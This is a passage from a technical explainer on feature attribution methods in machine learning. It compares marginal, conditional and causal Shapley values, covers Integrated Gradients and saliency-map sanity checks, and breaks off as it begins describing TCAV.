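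Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very simple model to show the difference. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and both are 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. For an input of (1, 1), the two versions give:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
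| Value with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Value with only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Contribution of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

In the marginal version, learning x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₂ gets zero. In the conditional version, learning x₂ reveals x₁, which raises the expected output by 0.5 if x₂ comes first and has no effect if x₂ comes second. Each feature therefore gets half the difference between the prediction and the average.

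### Impossible applicants

The marginal version can run the model on inputs that couldn't exist. Cickovic and Serafino mention loan amount and monthly repayment as naturally correlated features. Suppose half of a lender's past applicants borrowed £2,000 and repaid £100 a month, while the other half borrowed £20,000 and repaid £1,000 a month. If we fix the loan at £20,000 and draw the repayment from a random past applicant, half of the inputs pair a £20,000 loan with a £100 monthly repayment. Paying that off would take over 16 years even without interest, and the model wasn't trained on any such applicant.

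Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of default for the small loans and 30% for the large ones, so the average is 20%. We want to explain the prediction of 30% for someone with a large loan. The contributions depend on the model's output for the two impossible combinations:

| Output for a large loan with a small repayment | Output for a small loan with a large repayment | Contribution of loan amount | Contribution of repayment |
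|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.25 | −0.15 |

In the second row, the high repayment appears to count strongly in the applicant's favour. No real application would show this behaviour, so the lender couldn't detect it by testing the model's accuracy on real applicants. The conditional version gives +0.05 to each feature in both cases, because it never uses the impossible combinations.

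Partial dependence plots and permutation importance have the same problem, because they also change one feature without changing the others to match. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) report in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that researchers have shown that attributions relying on such mismatched inputs can be manipulated.

### Arguments for each version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but used the marginal version as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition, and they wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional one. They reason that an explanation of a model is about how its inputs affect its output, and that a computer program will accept any combination of inputs, whatever causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect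 of one input, we should therefore set it to a value without changing the others.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had done this in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They keep Lundberg and Lee's definition and warn that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They estimate how the absent features vary given the known ones, for example by giving more weight to rows that are close to the known values. They find that TreeSHAP could be highly inaccurate by this standard.

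Both groups reported experiments that favoured their own version, but each had chosen the standard used to judge the results. Aas and colleagues measured the distance from the conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured the distance from the marginal Shapley value, which for these models is the feature's weight times its difference from its average. These experiments show how well the software estimates each quantity, but they can't show which quantity makes a better explanation.

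Frye and colleagues offer better evidence for the conditional version. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features. In most rows, the values were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five values were close to 0 and the rest close to 1, or the reverse. They trained a model that identified every outlier correctly, then checked whether the first five features received the five largest contributions. The marginal version failed this test for a quarter of the outliers with hardly any noise and for two-thirds with the most noise. The conditional version failed far less often.

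The marginal version fails here because mixing two ordinary rows can create an outlier. If half the values come from a row of zeros and half from a row of ones, the model correctly classifies the mixed row as unusual, but the method created that row. The result does little to explain why a real row was unusual.

In another test, Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a new model on each of the 1,024 coalitions of answers and calculated how much each answer improved accuracy on average. These gains matched the conditional values. For an accurate model, the conditional version therefore shows which features help to predict the outcome.

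It can also give absurd results when the data are sparse, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Suppose an applicant's income, debt and age in days each occur only once in the data. Any one of these values identifies the applicant, so whichever feature comes first accounts for the whole prediction. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same contribution, whatever the model does. Treating similar values as matches avoids this, but the contributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

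They tried the conditional version on a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received non-zero contributions. This could lead to a serious mistake in an audit, because someone might conclude that the model uses a feature it isn't allowed to use.

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that Shapley's uniqueness theorem means little for model explanation when so many value functions are available. They prefer Baseline Shapley, which takes the values of absent features from one chosen input instead of averaging over many. It always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, and they prove a uniqueness result for it. But someone has to choose the baseline, and mixing its values with the applicant's can still produce impossible inputs.

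### Causes in the outside world

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose another value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The symbol "do" means that we imagine intervening in the world to set the known features to their values, then letting the consequences follow. Janzing and colleagues also use "do", but they set only the program's inputs, so nothing else changes and they get the marginal version.

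An example from Heskes and colleagues involves bike rentals. Season affects temperature, and temperature affects rentals. Suppose a model ignores season and adds 100 rentals for each degree. The average temperature is 14°C over the year, 6°C in winter and 15°C in autumn. On any day at 13°C, the model predicts 100 rentals fewer than average. These are the contributions for two such days:

| Version | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
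|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Causal, both orders | −400 | +300 | +50 | −150 |
| Causal, season first | −800 | +700 | +100 | −200 |

The marginal version gives the same explanation for both days. The causal versions reflect that 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between them depends on the context, since people sometimes give most of the credit to the earliest cause.

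With both orders, the conditional version would give the same numbers as the causal one here. The two versions differ when the model uses the cause but not the effect. If a model predicts hotel bookings from season alone, the conditional version gives temperature some credit because a warm day suggests summer. The causal version gives temperature none, since heating the air wouldn't change the season.

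Researchers disagree about the causal versions too. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to the version with both orders because it involves hypothetically setting an effect without the cause that produced it. They also object to putting causes first, because a cause then gets no credit for effects that appear only in combination with a feature further down the chain. They instead assign contributions to the arrows between features, and show that only their method has all four properties they selected.

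### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend the marginal version for explanations that are true to the model, meaning they describe how a particular model turns its inputs into an output. They recommend the conditional version for explanations that are true to the data, meaning they describe which features carry information about the outcome, even if the model uses others.

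Their example of being true to the model uses a logistic regression that predicts defaults on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the one that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they ordered the features by their marginal values. This was bound to happen, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the output by exactly the feature's marginal value. But it shows that an applicant who wants to change this model's output should look at the marginal values.

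For the other purpose, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by their conditional values found more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by their marginal values. This makes sense, because the lasso may have dropped a true gene and kept a correlated one, and conditional values give some credit to both.

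An elastic net is a regression similar to the lasso, but it tends to share weight among correlated features. Its marginal values identified the true genes about as well as the lasso's conditional values did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

The conditional version can also give credit to a feature that isn't among the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received some credit because it is correlated with the others. This could help reveal indirect discrimination. Cickovic and Serafino mention that women appeared to receive lower Apple Card credit limits in 2019 than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. A marginal attribution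 would give gender zero contribution in any such model, whereas a conditional one could show whether other features were acting as substitutes for it. Chen and colleagues admit that an ordinary correlation analysis could also show this.

### What the simulation measured

Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the weights that generated the data, not with what the trained models had learned. Low agreement can therefore mean that an explanation misdescribed the model, or that it correctly described a model that had learned something else.

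For example, suppose the target depends on x₁ alone, and a random forest uses a close copy, x₂, in half of its trees. An explanation that gives both features equal importance describes the forest well, but it would score lower in the simulation. The scores also don't quite match Chen and colleagues' idea of being true to the data. A feature with a true weight of zero can still help predict the target through its correlations, so a correct conditional explanation of a perfect model could also score lower.

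The post doesn't report a comparison with the trained models, which would separate these causes. The comparison would be easiest for the linear regression, because its marginal SHAP values follow directly from its fitted weights. With 50,000 rows, those weights should be close to the true ones unless the noise is heavy or some features are nearly identical. If agreement also fell sharply for the linear regression, heavy noise or nearly identical features would be more likely reasons than marginal SHAP failing to describe the regression.

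The simulation shows that a ranking from a trained model can be poor evidence about what drives the outcome, even when most correlations are weak. The contrast with the independent data is good evidence that correlation causes this problem, whether by affecting the model, the explanation or both. However, the simulation doesn't support the post's claim that these methods obscure the "real drivers of a model's behaviour".

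Correlation between inputs can affect SHAP rankings through the model itself. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset and compared their SHAP rankings. Several features, such as perimeter and area, reflect the size of a tumour's cell nuclei, and two of these had a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the ranking flipped between models 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Each ranking can be faithful to its own model, but a researcher who publishes one as a list of key predictors shouldn't expect others to replicate it.

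Many researchers read explanations this way. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model, and 42% of them drew conclusions about the data. Ragodos and colleagues also tested both methods on simulated data with known linear effects. The explanations often got even the signs of the effects wrong, including when the features were independent.

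One reason is that a SHAP value in a linear model is the feature's weight times the difference between a person's value and the average, so its sign depends on whether that value is above or below average. Dividing by that difference recovers the weight, and Ragodos and colleagues found that this helped. Cickovic and Serafino probably avoided this problem in their independent data because they compared rankings of the features' overall importance, which ignore signs.

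Other simulations define their targets more carefully. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) divides importance equally within groups of correlated features, but acknowledges that a model may legitimately use only one of them. It therefore describes its accuracy score as agreement with an equal split, not as absolute correctness. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses four definitions of importance and reports a separate score for each, so an estimate isn't penalized for measuring a different kind of importance.

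### Groups, estimated distributions and causal graphs

Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations for groups of related features, such as credit behaviour or demographics. In the loan example, we could treat loan amount and repayment as one feature. It would get the whole +0.10, and the model's output for impossible applicants would no longer matter because the two values would always come from the same row. Grouping also saves time because it leaves fewer coalitions. For this reason, *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, suggests it for models with many features.

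However, a group's contribution doesn't show which of its features the model used. An applicant who learns that "the loan" raised her risk can't tell whether to borrow less or repay more slowly. Correlations between groups also remain a problem, and Cickovic and Serafino warn that finding meaningful groups can become a research task in itself.

Software can form the groups from the data. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) grouped time-series variables, such as motion-sensor readings, using a measure that detects curved as well as straight-line relationships. It tested each explanation by removing the parts of the input ranked highest and measuring how much worse the model performed. On all four datasets, these groups did better than single features, random groups and groups based on ordinary correlation. Removing inputs can create unrealistic data, so this is weaker evidence than a test with known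 answers.

Conditional Shapley values don't require grouping features, but they do require estimating, for every coalition, how the absent features vary given the ones present. In *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), memory limits restricted one test to 21 features and an outcome. Errors in the estimates also carry over into the features' contributions.

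*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, to predict the model's output for each coalition from the known features alone. TabPFN often gave more accurate conditional values than existing methods when the model's output changed smoothly. For models with sudden jumps, such as decision trees, it was slightly less accurate than tree-based estimators but needed far less computation. Using a single regression for all the coalitions would have saved the most time, but TabPFN performed worse that way.

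Causal versions of Shapley values need a graph of what causes what, which most lenders don't have. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from the data. However, Heskes and colleagues constructed four causal structures in which two features have the same joint distribution, but the correct causal attributions are not the same for all four.

Causal methods can work very well when they have the right graph. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compared attributions with known causal effects in simulated data. For features that no other feature causes, its own method's attributions correlated almost perfectly with the true effects, and causal Shapley values were close behind. Conditional SHAP did considerably worse, and the researchers left it out of the tests with the most features. But they gave the causal methods the true mechanisms that generated the data, so the comparison doesn't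 show how well those methods would work for a lender whose graph was partly wrong.

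## An image classifier and its saliency maps

A photograph has far more features than a loan application, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Google's image classifier Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture has 268,203 features. The network scores each picture for 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Estimating Shapley values by adding the pixels in random orders would take about 89,000 runs of the network per order. Most methods for images use the gradient instead, because we can calculate it for every pixel at once.

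In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, which made the classifier useless, and found that some of the maps hardly changed.

### How the maps are made

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the score for one class, such as "junco", a small North American bird. Gradients measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, so they don't add up to the score. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value to give a rough estimate of that pixel's contribution.

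Gradients often vary erratically between neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad reduces this variation by averaging the maps for many copies of the picture, each with different random noise added. Occlusion, which needs no gradients, covers one patch of the picture at a time, for example with grey, and records how far the score falls.

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. Most image networks contain many ReLUs, operations that replace negative numbers with zero. When the calculation passes back through a ReLU, guided backpropagation also replaces any negative gradient with zero. The resulting maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps, but they no longer show the true rate of change.

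Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network layer by layer. In the basic version, each neuron divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose one input adds 3 to a neuron, another subtracts 1, and the neuron's share is 2. The inputs then get 3 and −1. The αβ-rule instead gives the positive inputs α times the share and the negative inputs −β times the share, where α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs get 2 and 0, and with α = 2 and β = 1, they get 4 and −2. In each case, the two amounts add up to 2, as the conservation rule requires. Sarpong and Commey note that one common version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input if the network uses ReLUs and has no bias terms.

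Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which represents the picture as many small grids of numbers called feature maps. In Inception v3, each grid has 8 × 8 cells. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid and multiplies the grid by this average. It then adds the resulting grids together, replaces negative totals with zero and enlarges the 8 × 8 result to cover the photograph, so each cell covers a square about 37 pixels wide. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying this map by the one from guided backpropagation.

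Many of these methods have settings, such as the size of the patch or the amount of noise. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that changing common settings, or even the random seed, could greatly alter the map. The average accuracy scores that researchers usually report hide these changes in individual maps.

### Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient can fall to zero when an output levels off. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though the whole rise in the output came from increasing x from its baseline of 0. An image classifier's output may level off in the same way when a picture contains more than enough evidence for a class.

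Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradients on the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, defines the contribution of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, this is like gradually brightening the photograph. The integral is the average gradient of feature i along the line, and the method multiplies it by the distance the feature moves. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

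These contributions satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to f(x) − f(x′). In each small step along the line, each feature changes the output by its gradient times the distance it moves. Summing these changes over all features gives the change in output for that step, and summing over all steps gives the total change from f(x′) to f(x).

Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the contributions with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two don't match. This check wouldn't help with Shapley sampling, because each order satisfies completeness automatically.

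For a linear model, each contribution is a weight times a distance from the baseline, as in the scorecard. Adebayo and colleagues give half that amount, which seems to be a slip because the contributions would then add up to only half the change in the output.

### The link to the Shapley value

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can both satisfy completeness and still give different contributions. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient at the point (α, α) on the line between them is α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂. Integrated Gradients averages these along the line, so the contributions are 1/3 and 2/3. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, as it did for x₁x₂.

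The two methods differ because the Shapley value adds each feature in a single jump, while Integrated Gradients increases them all together. We can get from one to the other by cutting each feature into m equal pieces and treating every piece as a separate player. If we add the pieces in random orders and total the Shapley values of the pieces of x₁, its share is (2m + 1)/(6m):

| Pieces per feature | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
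|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.335 | 0.665 |
| No limit | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When the pieces are tiny and added in a random order, about the same share of each feature has usually been added at any moment, so the path stays close to the straight line. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players in 1974. Economists use the resulting Aumann-Shapley value to divide the cost of a project among people with different demands, and Integrated Gradients applies the same formula to a network.

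Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same output differently, and neither answer is clearly better. Sundararajan and colleagues, who call the choice between them "somewhat subjective", give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed.

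Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the straight line is the natural path. Any path on which each feature moves steadily from the baseline to the input gives contributions that satisfy completeness. For x₁x₂², for example, changing x₁ first and then x₂ gives contributions of 0 and 1. They claimed that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal contributions to features with the same role and values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four new uniqueness results with different sets of axioms, so the method still has a mathematical justification, though it differs somewhat from the original one.

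Sundararajan and colleagues also require two networks with the same output for every input to get the same attributions. These two formulas always give the same output:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For an input of (3, 1), both formulas return 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for each. A version of LRP that assigns nothing to the constants gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first formula but 2 and −1 for the second. This difference is a defect if we want to know how the output depends on the inputs. It matters less if we want to know how a particular network calculates its output, since the two formulas do this differently.

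### Dark pixels and the black baseline

With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero attribution because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Nearly black pixels get little. If two pixels have values of 0.1 and 0.9 and the same average gradient of 2, their attributions are 0.2 and 1.8. Juncos often have dark heads, and a map with a black baseline would leave the darkest feathers almost blank even if the network relied on them to recognize the bird.

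A white baseline has the opposite problem. If the average gradients stayed at 2, the contributions would be −1.8 and −0.2, so the dark pixel would seem more important. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black because it represents the absence of any object. They acknowledge that random noise does too, but say black can give cleaner pictures of edges.

Gradient times input and LRP have what Higgs and colleagues call an implicit baseline, which is set by the method rather than chosen by the user. For gradient times input, the baseline is 0, and the colour this represents depends on how the software stores colours. If it rescales them to between −1 and 1, 0 is a medium grey, so pixels of that grey disappear from the map instead of black ones.

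### From numbers to a picture

Turning 268,203 attributions into a picture takes several steps, and each of them discards information. This invented example follows four pixels:

| Step | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue attributions | +0.6, −0.5, +0.1 | −0.3, −0.3, −0.2 | +4, +3, +1 | +0.1, +0.1, 0 |
| Sum over the colours | +0.2 | −0.8 | +8 | +0.2 |
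| Absolute value | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Brightness, from 0 to 255 | 51 | 204 | 255 | 51 |

Summing the colours makes pixels A and D look the same, although A's red and green values had strong opposite effects. Taking absolute values makes pixel B look like evidence for the class when it was evidence against it. Clipping replaces every number above a limit with the limit. Without it, C's large value would leave B with a brightness of only 26 and make A and D almost black. But clipping hides that C's contribution was ten times as large as B's.

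The last step sets the brightest pixel in every map to 255, so a map for a score of 20 can look just like one for a score of 0.2. The viewer also can't check completeness, because this step discards the original total of 7.6.

Many programs also blur the map, which makes it easier to read but spreads colour beyond the pixels with high scores. If the map still has both positive and negative values, blurring can also make neighbouring values cancel out. The software may then lay the map over the photograph or multiply the two. Multiplying makes the photograph's shapes visible wherever the map isn't zero, so the result can look sensible even if the map is poor.

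The sign of an attribution can carry important information. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and overlaid positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions were green and their interiors red, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries of lesions. A map of absolute values would have highlighted the whole lesion without showing this difference.

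### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues worried that people judge saliency maps by whether they look reasonable. They showed that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. The edge detector doesn't use the classifier at all, so its output can't explain a prediction. But a viewer who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network has recognized the bird's shape.

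In their first test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random values in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random. At each stage, they compared the new map with the original. They also randomized one layer at a time.

They used four measures of similarity. Two were Spearman rank correlations between the pixels' attributions, one using signed values and one using absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. All four measures were close to 0 between a saliency map and random noise.

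| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed, but SSIM stayed high |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The signs changed almost at once, but the bird remained visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map didn't change |

Another example used guided backpropagation maps for a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The maps for the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from those for a completely random one, so nobody could use them to find out what the trained network had learned.

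In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures instead of randomizing the weights, then trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could only guess the labels of new pictures. They used two sets of small grayscale pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes), but not ImageNet. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of the digit, and the digit's shape remained visible in the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

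Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges with a one-layer network that slides a 3 × 3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU to each result and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. The gradient changes at edges, so the network's structure can make edges appear in a map even if its weights are random, although a deep network is much more complicated.

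### Signs and zeros

The result for Integrated Gradients depends heavily on the measure used. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reported that several methods gave similar maps for trained and random networks. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the similarity was partly an artefact of how the maps were compared.

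Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black, so with a black baseline their attributions are zero for every network. If the comparison also ignores signs, these shared zeros rank lowest in both maps and bring the rank correlation close to 1. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 after half of their entries are set to zero in the same places.

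When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps fell to about 0.4, as we would expect from multiplying the same picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers, which gave an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. The sum of the attributions also approached 0 because the randomized network no longer gave the correct class a high score. Rescaling the brightness of each map had hidden this drop.

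In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues report correlations for both signed and absolute values. For Inception v3, the signed correlations for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input match those for the plain gradient, which they say passes the test. So Integrated Gradients values depend on the trained weights, but a viewer who sees only their absolute values may not notice when the weights are random.

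### Does a similar map mean a bad method?

Similar maps for the two networks could also both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit on a black background. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a good map for a random network might too, because there is nothing else to respond to. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre.

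They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular list. The network was correct about 77% of the time. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso, the correct answer, for the trained one.

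This shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model. But the evidence consists of example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye. The finding also doesn't help the doctor with the bone X-rays, whose map would have looked the same if the network had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a test both methods can pass may be too weak to distinguish between them.

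Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticize the test on different grounds in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared it with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they blurred the 30 regions with the highest attributions and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better in this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomization test.

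Part of the reason is that noise lowers SSIM, which is close to 0 when two maps have no pattern in common. A method that returned new random numbers each time, without using the network, would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother methods.

The other reason is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer, trained or random, can use it. The lower layers' strongest signals also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, with the strong ones five times as large, and we give them all random weights. When the weighted strong signals add up to a positive number, the weak ones make the overall sum negative only about 6% of the time.

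Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, many of the class scores hardly changed, so a faithful saliency map shouldn't have changed much either.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They only partly answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized every layer. The occlusion test isn't neutral, since blurring removes fine detail and may favour any method that highlights edges. Several of the researchers behind it also helped to invent LRP. The group still accepts that a map should change when the network's behaviour does, but recommends using the randomization test only to check whether the maps change at all.

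### Revised tests

Researchers have since changed the order of randomization and how they compare the maps. Binder and colleagues suggested that starting with the first layer could be more informative, because this removes strong signals that otherwise survive. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used both orders to test a method that explains why a network treats two pictures, such as a bee and a fly, as similar or different. With either order, the structure in the maps disappeared as soon as one layer was randomized.

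Another version compares the complexity of the maps instead of their similarity. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, calculates

score = (complexity for the random network − complexity for the trained network) / complexity for the trained network

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, for example, the score is 0.25. The score assumes that a trained network's map should concentrate on fewer pixels than a random network's. A method that always returned noise would now score about 0 instead of ranking first. But a method that highlighted one small area for the trained network and a different area of the same size for the random one would also score 0, even though its map had changed completely.

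As another test, the study compares the maps for two classes without changing the weights. If the map for "river" looks the same as the map for "airport", the maps don't explain what distinguishes the two classes.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps. It describes gradients and LRP as probabilities of following different routes backwards through the network, from the output to the pixels. It then measures how much these probabilities differ between the trained and randomized networks. They differed even when the maps looked alike, since different routes can end at the same pixels. The measure could help researchers study a method, but someone given only the map can't see the difference.

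### Comparison with regions marked by people

Localization benchmarks test whether a saliency map highlights the right part of a picture, which randomization tests can't show. People mark the relevant object or region, and the benchmark measures how well the map agrees with their marks. A common measure divides the area that both the person and the map highlight by the total area that either highlights. If a doctor marks 100 pixels, the map highlights 150, and 50 of these are the same, the score is 50/200 = 0.25.

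Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods on chest X-rays in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Grad-CAM generally agreed best with the regions that radiologists had marked, but all seven methods did significantly worse than other radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as we might expect from a map that starts as a coarse grid. Grad-CAM did better when the classifier was more confident.

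The radiologists marked where the disease was, but the classifier may have used other parts of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the network used the leaf to identify the butterfly, the map was correct, but it would still score lower when compared with an outline of the butterfly. A poor localization score can therefore come from a bad map or from a correct map of a classifier that relies on the wrong evidence, and the second may be more important for a doctor to know about.

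More recent benchmarks include vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and calculate attention weights that set how much each square draws on the others. These weights depend on the picture, so LRP no longer preserves the total as it passes the score back. *Playing the Network Backward* follows earlier work in treating the weights as constants. The resulting map explains how the network reached the score with those weights, but not why the weights have the values they do.

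On the transformer ViT-B/16, a new version of LRP from *Playing the Network Backward* had a better localization score than every other method compared, including methods designed for transformers. It scored 0.711, but only 0.624 when it used ordinary gradients for the attention layers. These scores are for the settings that gave good localization. One setting the paper introduces concentrates the attributions on the strongest routes through the network, and adjusting it can change the map without changing the classifier.

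## Stripes in a zebra classifier: testing concepts with TCAV

A saliency map can show that a classifier relied on a zebra's flank, but not whether the stripes, the colours or the outline mattered there. Each map also explains only one photograph, so finding out how the classifier recognizes zebras in general requires comparing many maps by eye. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to answer such questions. The analyst chooses a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV measures how often moving a zebra picture towards that concept would raise the network's output for "zebra".

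### From example pictures to a score

The analyst defines the concept by collecting pictures of it, for example photographs of striped objects, and also collects a set of random photographs. The pictures needn't come from the training data, and the network needs no retraining. The method then has four steps:

1. Run both sets of pictures through the network and record the activations of one layer, the list of numbers that the layer passes on for each picture.
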